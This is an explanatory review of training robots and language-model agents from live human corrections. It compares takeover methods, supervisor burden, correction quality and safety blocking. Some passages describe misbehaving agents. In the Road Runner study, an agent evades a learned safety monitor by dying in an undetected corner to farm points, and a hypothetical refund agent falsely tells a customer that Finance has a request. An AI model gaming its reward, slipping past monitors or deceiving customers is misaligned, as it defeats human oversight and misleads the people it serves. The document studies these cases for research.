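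Yan and colleagues don't say whether these times include watching the robot until it needs help. If they don't, adding that time could reverse the comparison. Suppose the operator watches every run, each run lasts as long as a demonstration, and each failed run yields one correction. Before the corrections, the cube-sorting robot failed 76% of the time, so 25 corrections would take about 33 runs and 27 minutes, compared with 21 minutes for the demonstrations. The Tower of Hanoi robot failed only 46% of the time, so its 25 corrections would take 17 minutes, compared with 8 minutes for the demonstrations.

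The cost ratio C is 1 by definition when only time in control counts, because a second of correction then counts the same as a second of demonstration. If time spent watching the robot also counted, C would be about 6 for the cubes and 4.5 for the Tower of Hanoi. A second of correction may also achieve less. *Q-OIL* (2026) found that interventions were less efficient than demonstrations for all eight participants, relative to the shortest way of doing the same thing.

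An experiment can avoid much of this problem by giving both methods the same number of complete runs. Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, compared 100 extra demonstrations with 100 correction runs, collected in four rounds, on eight tasks. If a supervised run takes about as long as a demonstration, the two methods take roughly equal operator time, even counting all the time spent watching. Demonstrations raised average success from about 26% to 58%, while corrections raised it to 94%.

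The advantage of corrections over extra demonstrations varied widely between tasks. When a simulated robot had to open a fridge and pick up a radio, extra demonstrations lowered success from 39.6% to 30.4%, while corrections raised it to 90.0%. When a real robot prepared breakfast bowls, demonstrations alone raised success from 4% to 76%, and corrections raised it to 96%. The equal-time argument is weaker for the two simulated tasks, because a program made the corrective movements and a person only chose when to start and stop them.

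As the robot improves, operators spend a larger share of their time watching it. Over the four rounds, the time Ai and colleagues' operators spent in control fell by 72% per run. If the runs stay equally long, each second of correction then requires about 3.6 times as much supervision as at the start. *AutoIntervene* (2026), which tested automatic switching between robot and operator, also reports that operators spent less time in control, but this measure excludes time spent watching.

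One remedy is to have each person supervise several robots. In HELP, two people look after twelve. One does all the steering by remote control, while the other walks the floor, calls for takeovers and resets the scenes. The robots reached success rates of 80% to 95% on four real tasks. Software can also monitor the robots. In *REVOLVE* (2026), a model that interprets camera images monitored 400 runs and triggered corrections automatically, which cut human time from 2.67 hours to 0.13. The saving depends on the model detecting failures, and a missed failure does more harm in some jobs than in others.

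### What to keep from a corrected run

A corrected run also contains long stretches in which the robot was in control, which HG-DAgger discards. *Pixel-UMI* (Liu, Tao et al., 2026) tested whether keeping them helps, using two tasks that involve a lot of contact, folding a cardboard box and hanging up a jacket. The first policy had trained on people's movements with handheld grippers and got only 6.8% of the way through the tasks on average. An operator then corrected its runs in two rounds, collecting 60 successful runs per task in each round.

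| Training data, in addition to the handheld demonstrations | Average progress after round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|
| Only the stretches under human control | 47.3% | 69.8% |
| The complete corrected runs | 50.7% | 79.8% |

Both rows use the same corrected runs, so keeping the robot's stretches added 10 points without taking more of the operator's time. A policy trained only on the complete corrected runs, without the handheld demonstrations, reached 73.4%. This result still depended on the demonstrations, because the operator had been correcting a policy trained on them. Liu and colleagues note that successful robot runs on these tasks are often hard to collect without starting from such a policy.

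Ai and colleagues got the opposite result on their two simulated tasks, where training on the interventions alone did better than training on everything. The robot's stretches include the mistakes that made the operator step in, and a policy trained to imitate everything will imitate those too. Zhai and colleagues use a model to cut out idle stretches and those that lead to failure. With the same amount of human recovery data, success rates rose 1.5 to 3 times as much as they did with training on the human data alone. The robot's stretches therefore seem worth keeping once the mistakes are removed, though Liu and colleagues' result, from 20 trials per task, suggests that careful cutting isn't always necessary.

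### When failures are cheap

The final tests in all these experiments used the tasks the robots had trained for, with objects in varied positions. They therefore measure how well human time addresses a robot's own mistakes, but not the other benefit of live correction, which is discovering situations that nobody included in training.

A failed run also does little harm in a laboratory. Somebody picks up the cube or straightens the shirt, and the robot tries again, so an operator can let a mistake develop and record the recovery. RaC in particular needs a familiar position for the robot to go back to. If a failure can't be undone, Hu and colleagues end the test run and score it as failed.

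The support worker can follow RaC's rules when the refund agent falsely claims that Finance has a request. She retracts the claim, handles the request as she normally would, and ends the practice run there. A payment to the wrong account may be impossible to undo. For those cases, she would have to record her corrections in a practice database or stop the payment before it goes out.

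## Experiments on the supervisors: quality and burden of live correction

To stop a bad payment in time, somebody has to be watching, notice the problem and know what to do instead. Most of the proofs assume an expert who gives the right answer whenever the agent asks. Studies of real supervisors show that people often step in late and many of their corrections are poor.

### Labelling a robot's mistakes from video

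In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016), ten students trained a real robot arm to push at a cluster of four objects until one object's centre was at least 10 centimetres from the centres of the others. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. The student then built on these to train two policies, one with 40 more demonstrations and the other with DAgger, by labelling 40 of the robot's own runs. The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained with DAgger about 40%. Michael Laskey, who led the study, also led the work on DART.

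To label a run, a student watched it on video at half speed and used a mouse to show how the arm should have moved at each moment. The robot never carried out these commands, so the student had to imagine their results, whereas someone steering a robot constantly adjusts to what it has just done.

To test how much this matters, Laskey and colleagues asked five of the students to steer the robot through five runs each and then reproduce their own commands in the labelling program. The labels matched the original commands poorly, with a correlation of 0.60 for the arm's rotation and 0.22 for its extension (1 would be a perfect match).

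The robot's own runs were also harder to learn from. They led to positions where the arm had to back up or change direction suddenly, which the demonstrations rarely required. On held-out examples of the kind each policy had trained on, the policies trained with labels were off by an average of 3.4 millimetres per movement, compared with 2.1 for the others. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 20-point gap came from bad labels and how much from harder positions. It also compares equal numbers of runs rather than equal hours. Labelling at half speed takes at least twice as long as the run, so the gap might be larger if the hours were equal.

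A simulation removed human error by using a program as the expert. On 100 randomly generated grids, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding penalty squares. DAgger did better than cloning when the agent could learn only a simple linear rule. When the agent used large decision trees, which could represent the expert's policy, both methods matched the expert equally quickly. This held even when 30% of the labels were random, although both methods then needed more data. The result fits Foster and colleagues' later proof that asking the expert has no general advantage once the agent can copy the expert exactly.

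A limited agent doesn't always benefit from DAgger either. Laskey and colleagues prove that such an agent can settle permanently on the wrong policy. Their example is an agent that can learn only "always go left" or "always go right", and adopts whichever direction the expert has recommended more often. Going left is better overall, but the expert recommends going right once the agent is on the right-hand side, where it sometimes lands by accident. If the first demonstrations contain too many of these accidents, the agent starts going right. Most of the labels it then collects are "right", so it never changes. More demonstrations would fix this, because the expert usually stays on the left.

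If the agent starts from a single demonstration, its chance of getting stuck can be as high as one in four, but the chance becomes small with many demonstrations. DAgger's guarantee still holds because it compares the agent with the best policy for the states the agent visited, and the best policy in those states is to go right.

### Taking over instead of labelling

HG-DAgger, the takeover method from the robot experiments on human time, was partly a response to these problems. DAgger can give the human some control by tossing a weighted coin at every step to decide whose command the machine obeys. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues argue in *HG-DAgger* that this tends to make drivers overcorrect, because the car responds to the wheel only some of the time, which feels like a delay. HG-DAgger avoids this by giving the driver full control during a takeover.

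Kelly and colleagues tested this on a car weaving between parked cars on a two-lane road. Every method started with 10,000 recorded driver commands and added at most 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or cloning. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, as the human's share of control fell from 85% to about 44%. Kelly and colleagues suspect the apparent delay made the labels less accurate.

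Kelly and colleagues also tested the policies on a real car, with simulated obstacles. In 5,000 recorded steps, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, while the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. The researchers consider this too little data for a firm conclusion. They also warn that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where a person can't recognise danger and react quickly.

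Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) report in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that, even in simulated driving, supervisors sometimes reacted too slowly or waited to see whether the agent would recover by itself. Some took over too late to prevent a crash. Late corrections also produced worse policies than prompt ones. A driver who takes over just before the car hits a tree shows how to avoid the tree but not how to stay on the road. Hu and colleagues found recoveries very useful as training data, but recoveries do not replace examples of avoiding the first mistake.

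Zhu and colleagues propose asking supervisors afterwards roughly how late their interventions were. Their software uses the answers to estimate which earlier actions led to each intervention, and trains the policy to avoid those actions. This reduced crashes in simulation.

More experienced supervisors may step in later. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people the same recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Each person could step in once per tunnel. The 11 novices did so significantly earlier than the 16 people with more experience, who gave the robot more time to recover on its own. Waiting may be sensible for completing the task, but it could make the corrections less useful for training.

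### Letting the robot ask

A supervisor who decides when to step in has to watch all the time. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot's software makes that decision. It gives each state two scores and requests help if either is too high.

*Novelty* measures how unfamiliar the state is. The developer trains five copies of the policy on different random samples of the human's data. The actions they output tend to differ more in unfamiliar states, so the novelty score is the variance of those actions.

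*Risk* is 1 minus the estimated chance that the robot will complete the task from its current state. It covers states that are familiar but difficult. When a robot has to put a ring over a cylinder, for example, novelty is low because every demonstration includes that step, but a small error can ruin the attempt.

The developer chooses a budget α, the share of steps on which the robot should request help. If α is 1%, the robot requests help when either its novelty score or its risk score is higher than in 99% of the states it has visited so far. The software recalculates both thresholds after every run. Since either score can trigger a request, the total can be nearly twice the budget. In one test, novelty triggered requests on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%.

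This is a convenient way to ration a person's time, but the thresholds don't depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If 3% of states are dangerous, a robot with a 1% budget will miss many of them.

Once the human has control, she keeps it until the robot's proposed action is close to hers and its estimated risk is below the median. This condition is deliberately strict, because longer interventions mean fewer switches. Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the human as

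B = C × (L + I).

In this formula, C is the number of times control passes to the human (elsewhere, C is the cost ratio), L is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and I is the average length of an intervention. Suppose a support worker loses 60 seconds each time she leaves her own work to read a chat and then returns to it, and each correction takes 30 seconds. Ten interventions then take 15 minutes of her time, ten of which go to switching. One long intervention may therefore be less of a burden than several short ones.

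The first test used a single simulated robot and the ring task. In successful training runs, ThriftyDAgger averaged 0.88 interventions and 43.6 human actions per run, compared with 1.49 interventions and 20.3 actions for HG-DAgger. By the formula, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden only if a switch takes at least as long as about 38 actions. But the formula leaves out the time the supervisor spends watching, which HG-DAgger requires throughout.

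After training, the ThriftyDAgger policy succeeded alone in 73 of 100 runs and the HG-DAgger policy in 57. The comparison is uneven because ThriftyDAgger had collected about 2.4 times as many human actions during training. With a human available to help, each succeeded in all 20 test runs, while LazyDAgger, an earlier method in which the robot asks for help when it predicts that its action would differ too much from the human's, succeeded in 11 of 20.

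### Ten people and three robots

Hoque and colleagues then asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots doing the ring task at the same time. Between requests, the participants played a memory game of matching cards, which represented work that needs concentration, such as writing a paper. With HG-DAgger they had no time for the game, because they had to watch all three robots. SafeDAgger is similar to LazyDAgger but hands control back sooner.

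| Method | Tasks completed by the robots | Interventions | Time spent steering | Pairs of cards found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | 533 s | No game |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 448 s | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 415 s | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 365 s | 33.0 |

These are averages per person. ThriftyDAgger's robots completed 80% more tasks than those using HG-DAgger or LazyDAgger, and people had more time for their own work. The steering times also understate the burden of HG-DAgger, which required participants' attention for the whole session, 793 seconds on average.

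In a survey, people found HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger more demanding and frustrating than the other two methods. They struggled to follow three robots at once under HG-DAgger, and some felt that SafeDAgger kept requesting help in nearly the same situation. SafeDAgger interrupted people more than twice as often as they chose to step in themselves, and its robots completed the fewest tasks. So letting the robot decide when to request help isn't enough to reduce the burden.

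The results are encouraging for jobs where a missed request does little harm, as in this study, where it led at worst to a failed attempt in a simulator. Interruptions to the memory game were also all about equally disruptive, whereas a support worker might be interrupted during a difficult call.

Researchers still measure burden in different ways. *Easy-IIL* (2026) uses the share of actions that the human performs and a survey of mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The share of actions ignores watching and switching. It can also vary greatly between people, so an estimate based on one operator could easily be wrong for another. Ai and colleagues had three operators with different amounts of experience train a robot to hang up a mug. After the first round of corrections, the operators had been in control for 16.1%, 34.6% and 16.4% of the time.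 By the end of the third round, their cumulative shares had fallen to 11.8%, 19.9% and 14.7%.

### How good the corrections are

Taking control lets people see the effects of their commands, but their corrections can still be poor. In the *Q-OIL* study, eight people familiar with steering robots supervised a simulated arm over about 2,000 runs as it learned three tasks. The researchers trained a strong policy for each task and used it to estimate the value of every state and action. This let them judge each correction, which is hard on a real robot.

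People usually took over after the robot had made little progress, or gone backwards, over its last several steps. Its latest action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times, so people were not usually reacting to a single bad action. The correction therefore often comes some time after the first mistake, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

The human's action was better than the robot's own in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. The researchers estimated that finishing the task took 3.16 times as many steps after a human's corrective action as after the best possible one, compared with 1.91 times for actions in full demonstrations. In 30.1% of interventions, the robot was further from completing the task at the end than at the start.

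Those figures may understate how well people performed. The measure is itself a trained model, and it counts any detour against the human. An operator who moved the robot back to a familiar position, as Hu and colleagues recommend, might appear to set the task back. People also took over in awkward positions that rarely occur in demonstrations. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the assumption that the supervisor always knows the right action.

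Good corrections can also cause problems if the person solves the task differently from the robot. For example, a person might grasp an object from the left when the robot is learning to grasp it from the right. The robot then has conflicting examples to copy.

Many researchers test their methods with simulated supervisors, often ones that step in as soon as the robot chooses a bad action. In the *Q-OIL* study, this kind of supervisor produced a different ranking of six training methods than four people who tried them on two tasks. A simulated supervisor that stepped in when progress stalled produced the same ranking as the people. It predicted individual takeovers much less well, and only 17.5% of the takeovers it predicted actually happened. Rankings based on simulated supervisors therefore need checking with people, even if the simulation seems realistic.

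### Learning from corrections of mixed quality

*Q-OIL* deals with poor corrections by treating them as suggestions. It gives the robot a small extra reward for actions that a human took, but it also rewards completing the task, so the robot can abandon suggestions that don't work. A real two-armed robot trained this way reached 50% success at putting a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. A method that combined copying the corrections with trial and error never completed the task. In simulations where the corrections came from a perfect expert, HG-DAgger was competitive with *Q-OIL*, but *Q-OIL*'s advantage grew as the corrections got worse.

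Poor corrections are especially common on humanoid robots, which are hard to steer. In *ROVE* (2026), a supervisor pauses a humanoid that is about to fail, and an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset tries to match the robot's posture before taking control. The match is never perfect, and the operator can't feel what the robot's hands are touching. Even skilled operators begin by hesitating, pulling the hands back or getting used to the robot's position. The task moves forward again only after this "adaptation" stage.

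When the *ROVE* researchers trained the robot to copy whole interventions, as HG-DAgger does, it did worse than with demonstrations alone and often hesitated. Their own method works as follows:

1. They mark the point in each intervention where adaptation ends and real progress begins.
2. They train a model to estimate, from camera images, how close the robot is to finishing. Its training data include robot runs, interventions and videos of people doing the tasks with their own hands.
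3. The model scores each short series of actions by how much it improves the robot's prospects, and labels the top 30% as good.
4. The policy trains on both good and bad actions, with their labels. When the robot works alone, the software steers it towards the good ones.

Over three rounds, success at erasing a whiteboard rose from 45.0% to 80.0%, and success at putting bread into a toaster rose from 56.7% to 86.7%. The robot also had more data in each round, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the scoring alone.

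To check whether separating out the adaptation stage mattered, the researchers treated the whole intervention as recovery in one version of the whiteboard test. Success fell from 65% to 50%, but the difference is only three runs out of 20, so it could be chance. Plain copying failed on both tasks, which is better evidence that developers shouldn't treat everything a supervisor does as a good example.

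A support worker who takes over a refund chat has a similar adaptation stage. She may first ask the customer to repeat something or send a vague holding message while she reads the conversation, so an agent that imitated the whole exchange could learn to stall.

### Watching for rare disasters

A reinforcement learning agent normally has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it, so if some actions are never acceptable, a person has to block them before they take effect. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Trial without Error* with agents learning three Atari games. The researchers declared one kind of event in each game catastrophic: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting one's own barriers in *Space Invaders*, and losing a life on the first level of *Road Runner*.

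For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the person replaced its action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a second program, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over for the rest of the agent's training.

Unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents supervised first by the person and then by the Blocker caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders*. In *Road Runner*, supervision cut the death rate by a factor of 50.

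The blocking had to continue even after the agents had learned to play well. When the researchers only penalised catastrophes instead of blocking them, the agents never stopped causing them. When an agent went a long time without a catastrophe, further training partly erased what it had learned about avoiding one. In *Pong*, the probability of a particular catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 30%.

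The *Road Runner* agent also found a gap in an early Blocker. The agent could score more points on the first level than on the second, and dying at the right moment let it repeat the first. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer to kill it. The Blocker failed to detect the danger there, and deaths rose almost to the unsupervised rate. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training examples and retrained it, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. Briefly checking recorded data can therefore greatly improve live safety.

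The larger problem is the human labour. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

time per frame × frames per catastrophe × number of catastrophes needed for training.

In *Pong*, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. The total was low because the untrained agent attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 frames. Once it had learned to avoid them, it attempted one about every 100,000 frames, so collecting 120 examples from the trained agent would take 110 days of continuous watching. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the time is estimated at a year or more.

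The same calculation applies to refunds. Suppose the support worker checks only payments, spends 30 seconds on each, and finds that one in 100 is wrong. Collecting 120 wrong payments would take all of her 100 hours. If only one in 1,000 were wrong, collecting the same number would take 1,000 hours. Each example of a disaster therefore takes longer to collect from live work when the agent is safer.

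Saunders and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the labour. An agent could seek out catastrophes, for instance in a simulator, so that people don't have to wait for them. Software could also call a person only when the agent approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar state, but it would have to recognise every new kind of catastrophe. In some jobs, the software could hold a suspicious action until someone had time to review it. This would work better for refunds than for driving, because a payment can usually wait.

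Researchers have since tried to automate more of the supervisor's job. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) uses a classifier, trained with human help, to detect unsafe states. A safe policy trained on human demonstrations then takes control, so the live corrections come from data recorded in advance. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second agent alongside the robot to decide when to intervene, what to do and when to hand back control. A person must still be available to take over when the second agent misses a danger.

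## Training experiments on language-model agents

A robot that misses a collar can go back to a familiar position and try again almost as if nothing had happened. This is harder for a language-model agent because everything it writes becomes part of its state. If the refund agent falsely tells a customer that Finance has the request and then reopens the order, the order looks the same as it would to the support worker, but the agent's transcript still contains the false claim.

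Lauffer, Deng and colleagues measured this drift in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*. Two agents trained by behaviour cloning on an expert model's runs worked on the same ten programming problems as the expert. The researchers used another model to convert each history into a list of numbers, then compared the agents' histories with the expert's after every turn. The gap narrowed slightly until about turn 10, widened sharply until turn 30 and then kept growing. The measure also picks up harmless differences in wording, so it doesn't show how much of the drift consisted of mistakes.

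### Handing over partway through a task

Lauffer and colleagues tried to correct the drift by letting a student model get into trouble and having the expert model get it out. They call the resulting examples on-policy expert corrections, and collect them as follows:

1. The student starts fixing a bug in a codebase, reading files and running commands.
2. At a turn drawn at random between 0 and 30, the expert takes over. Software rewrites the history in the expert's usual format, but nothing tells the expert that another model produced it.
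3. The expert continues until it submits a fix.
4. Automatic tests check the fix. The developer discards runs that fail, and runs in which the student finished before the handover.
5. The student trains on the expert's turns only. Its own turns stay in the history, but it doesn't learn to imitate them.

In one run, the student spent 29 turns rereading the same few files without finding the fault in YamlLint, a program that checks configuration files. The expert then took over and found and fixed the fault.

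Under DAgger, the expert would only have stated what it would do at each turn, and no test could have checked that advice. Letting the expert finish the task makes testing possible, but the method loses DAgger's theoretical guarantee.

The two students had 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The larger student's expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and the smaller student's was another 32-billion-parameter model. The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Compared with cloning complete expert runs, training with handovers raised the number of issues solved by 14% for the smaller student and 13% for the larger one. These are relative gains, and for the larger student they came from mixing the two kinds of run:

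| Further training for the larger student | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 2,000 expert runs | 34.4% |
| 3,000 expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 expert runs and 961 handover runs | 39.0% |
| 2,000 expert runs and 961 handover runs | 40.0% |

The 13% is the relative difference between 39.0% and 34.4%, which amounts to 23 issues. Some of that could be luck, but the gap was similar with about 3,000 runs of each kind. In early experiments, the mixture also did better than either kind of run alone, which fits Li and Zhang's argument for combining demonstrations with answers.

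In the table, the 961 handover runs improved the student more than 2,039 extra expert runs did. By this rough estimate, which rests on a difference of 15 issues, the mixture was the better choice as long as a handover run took less than about 2.1 times the resources of an expert run. The timing of the handover made little difference. Students trained on handovers in turns 0 to 6 solved 31.0% of issues, compared with 32.6% for those trained on handovers in turns 16 to 30.

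### Successful runs that teach bad habits

Some runs that passed the tests were still harmful to train on. Small models often get stuck in loops, such as reading a file in pieces for dozens of turns, but may still solve easy problems. The long series of nearly identical actions in such a run then has a large influence on training. Lauffer and colleagues removed any run with the same action three times in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands.

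This rule excluded only 3.6% of the larger student's runs and 8.5% of the smaller one's. Without the rule, the larger student solved 36.4% of issues instead of 40.0%, and the smaller student scored 11% instead of 17% on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, which was below its 13.3% before this training.

The larger model also lost nearly all the benefit of the handover runs when it trained on every turn, including the student's own, and solved 31.8% of issues. The smaller student did equally well with or without the student's turns. Training on runs that the students completed alone and that passed the tests helped the smaller student little or not at all, and made the larger one much worse. The robot experiments gave mixed results on whether to keep the machine's own part of a corrected run. For software agents, passing a test at the end evidently isn't enough to show which turns are worth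 copying.

This would be harder at a refund desk, because no automatic test can judge a whole conversation. An agent might issue the right refund after asking the customer for the order number four times. A person would have to notice the repeated questions before the ticket became a training example.

### Mixing student and teacher turn by turn

Li and colleagues stayed closer to the original DAgger. Before every turn, a weighted coin toss determines whether the student or the teacher acts. Either way, the teacher supplies its preferred action, and the student trains on it. The student's mistakes therefore appear in the history but not as training targets.

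They ran five rounds of 512 tasks each. The teacher took every turn in round one, 80% of turns in round two and 60% in the remaining three rounds. Having the teacher take most turns is meant to prevent the waste that Ross and colleagues saw when Mario got stuck, but it also limits how far the student can stray. Even in the last round, the student would take all the turns in only about 1% of five-turn stretches, whereas after release it takes every turn.

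The students had 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model. Li and colleagues compared their method with three others:

- Behaviour cloning used 684 teacher runs that had passed the tests.
- GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning. The student made eight attempts at each task and learned from the differences between attempts that passed the tests and attempts that failed.
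- In on-policy distillation, the student took every turn and the teacher indicated how likely it would have been to write each token.

They also tried a version with a single handover, in which the student acted for up to 40 turns and the teacher then finished the task. The teacher labelled the student's turns as well as its own, unlike in Lauffer and colleagues' method.

| Training method | 4-billion student | 8-billion student |
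|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Behaviour cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Single handover, every turn labelled | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The percentages are for 466 issues from SWE-bench Verified. They are useful for comparing ways of training small models, but much larger models score far higher. Turn-by-turn mixing beat on-policy distillation, the strongest baseline, by 3.9 and 3.6 points (about 18 and 17 issues), and behaviour cloning by 4.4 and 6.4 points.

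The methods received different amounts of data. GRPO used only 293 tasks, so its poor result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. The cloned students also had far fewer runs to learn from than the 2,560 available for turn-by-turn mixing. For the smaller student, however, Li and colleagues also compared methods at equal numbers of training samples, testing on 100 of the issues. Cloning peaked at 20% and fell to 19% with more data, while mixing reached 26%. The gap of seven issues is small, but cloning's levelling-off resembles the kart-track result, where more laps by the expert didn't help.

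Li and colleagues also let the smaller student work alone and calculated how much its choices differed from the teacher's in the states it reached. With cloning, the difference fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. It stayed near 0.10 with mixing.

### If the expert were a person

Both experiments rely on a model as the expert, which can read a 40-turn history and answer in seconds, for thousands of runs at once. If Li and colleagues' 2,560 runs had averaged 30 turns, a person labelling every turn at the refund desk's rate of two minutes each would have needed 2,560 hours, and the support worker has only 100.

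Her labels would also contain less information. When a model labels a turn, it usually writes out some reasoning before the action, and the student learns from both. A person handling a refund just clicks a button. She could explain each click, but that would take longer still.

Handovers would probably suit the expert better than labels. She would read the history once and then do her normal job, instead of stopping to say what she would have done in a conversation someone else is conducting. Lauffer and colleagues suggest that people could take the expert's part in their method, but they tested it only with models. The estimate of 2.1 expert runs per handover is therefore a guide to how much the student learns from each kind of run, and the time a person would need for each is still unknown.

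### Corrections prepared in advance

An expert would save time if she could write corrections once and reuse them for every later version of the agent. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, found two obstacles to this. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash mathematics problems, then asked it to correct any error in its answer without telling it whether there was one. The model did worse on the second try: it corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of problems and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8%.

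They then trained the model on stored corrections. One set contained the model's own successful corrections, and another paired wrong answers with right answers to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone.

| Training examples | First answer right | Second answer right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% |
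| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| Successful corrections and unchanged right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones, and unchanged right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% |

The largest gain from the first answer to the second was 1.8 points, partly because the models learned to change very little. In the last row, no answer went from wrong to right or from right to wrong on the second attempt.

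The other obstacle was covariate shift, because training changed the model's mistakes while the training examples stayed the same. The model became better at correcting wrong answers that its original version had written, but worse at correcting its own current answers. Similarly, corrections that an expert writes for this month's agent may not match the mistakes next month's agent makes. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) makes the same objection to stored error data for models that use software tools, and its method generates new errors during training.

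Kumar and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning on the model's current attempts, including an extra reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one. Before training, the model's second answers scored 11.2 points lower than its first. After training, they scored about 4.4 points higher, an improvement of 15.6 points. This took no expert time, but it required a known right answer to every problem.

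No person wrote the corrections in these experiments, and a support worker might write better ones. But even good corrections wouldn't remove the second obstacle, because it comes from the mistakes in the examples.

### Planted errors

If the mistakes in the training data are the problem, a developer could try to insert the right ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, borrowed this idea from self-driving cars, where engineers shift the camera's position in the training data and teach the car to steer back into its lane.

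The experiments used three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on two tasks, four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. The researchers studied the errors that such models make and wrote a program to produce similar ones. They inserted these errors into a fifth of the worked solutions, with one to four in each. After each inserted error came the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. The models trained on that sentence and the correct step, but not on the error.

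The planted errors were realistic. For multiplication, Wu and colleagues took 100 real errors from each model and used the program to generate 10,000 candidate errors for each one. At least 95% of the real errors appeared exactly among the candidates. Yet accuracy rose by less than 5 points in multiplication. In Sudoku, it rose by roughly 10 points for two of the models and did not rise for the third.

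To find out why, Wu and colleagues cut solutions off right after the first error and let the models continue. On Sudoku, one model recognised 94% of planted errors but only 8% of real ones. The real errors came from a version of the same model trained on clean solutions. On multiplication, the same model recognised 78% of real errors but corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of planted ones. Models often identified a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step.

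That last behaviour suggests an explanation. A model makes an error where it assigns the wrong step the highest probability, and that step remains the most probable even after the model has announced a mistake. A planted error is usually at a step the model would have got right, so it stands out. The program could produce nearly every real error and still put most of its errors where the model would not make them.

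Robot noise has less of this weakness because it disturbs the robot in the same way as the policy's own errors. A deliberately inserted multiplication error is unrelated to the reason a model gets a calculation wrong. The RaC paper raises a similar objection to staged failures.

The result may not extend to larger models or to agents that can check their work. A model multiplying numbers without tools can rely only on its own text, while a refund agent can look up whether Finance has the request. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) describes a way to plant errors in examples for agents like the refund agent. Software inserts a wrong tool call just before one of the expert's actions and begins that action with a remark about recovering. The wrong call always uses a tool the agent has, but the example corrects it at the next step, while real mistakes can stay hidden for much longer.

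### Recoveries from real failures

In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026; Xu Hu's group, not the group that developed RaC) examined 619 failed runs by six agents that operate desktop applications. In more than half, the root cause was a mistake in planning or in reading the screen, such as choosing a record from the wrong year. Wrong clicks and other faults in carrying out an action caused 19.1% of the failures, compared with an estimated 71.2% of the planted errors in an older data set. The real mistakes took a median of 17 steps to become evident, whereas in the older data set a correction immediately follows each planted error.

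They therefore built their training examples from real failures:

1. Software joins short office tasks into longer ones and records the correct value at every step.
2. Several agents attempt the tasks. When one fails, the software compares its run with the correct values to find the mistake that caused the failure.
3. The software restores the computer to a point between 0 and 25 steps after the mistake. A student model tries to finish the task from there, with a hint about which step was wrong. If it fails, it gets more specific hints, and if it never succeeds, a stronger model takes its place.
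4. The developer keeps runs that end with the task complete, and deletes the hints. The student then has to learn to notice the mistake without being told.

This produced 8,577 examples. After training on them, a 35-billion-parameter student model recognised 35.2% of the mistakes in its own failed runs, up from 19.9%. When it started tasks from scratch on the benchmark that supplied the original office tasks, the share it completed in at least one of three attempts rose from 9.2% to 24.5%.

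Hu and colleagues also trained the same model on an equal amount of text from successful runs on the same tasks. Trained this way, the model recognised 23.6% of its mistakes and completed 13.8% of the tasks. This comparison is good evidence that an expert's recoveries can improve a model more than further demonstrations, even when a developer collects all the recoveries in advance.

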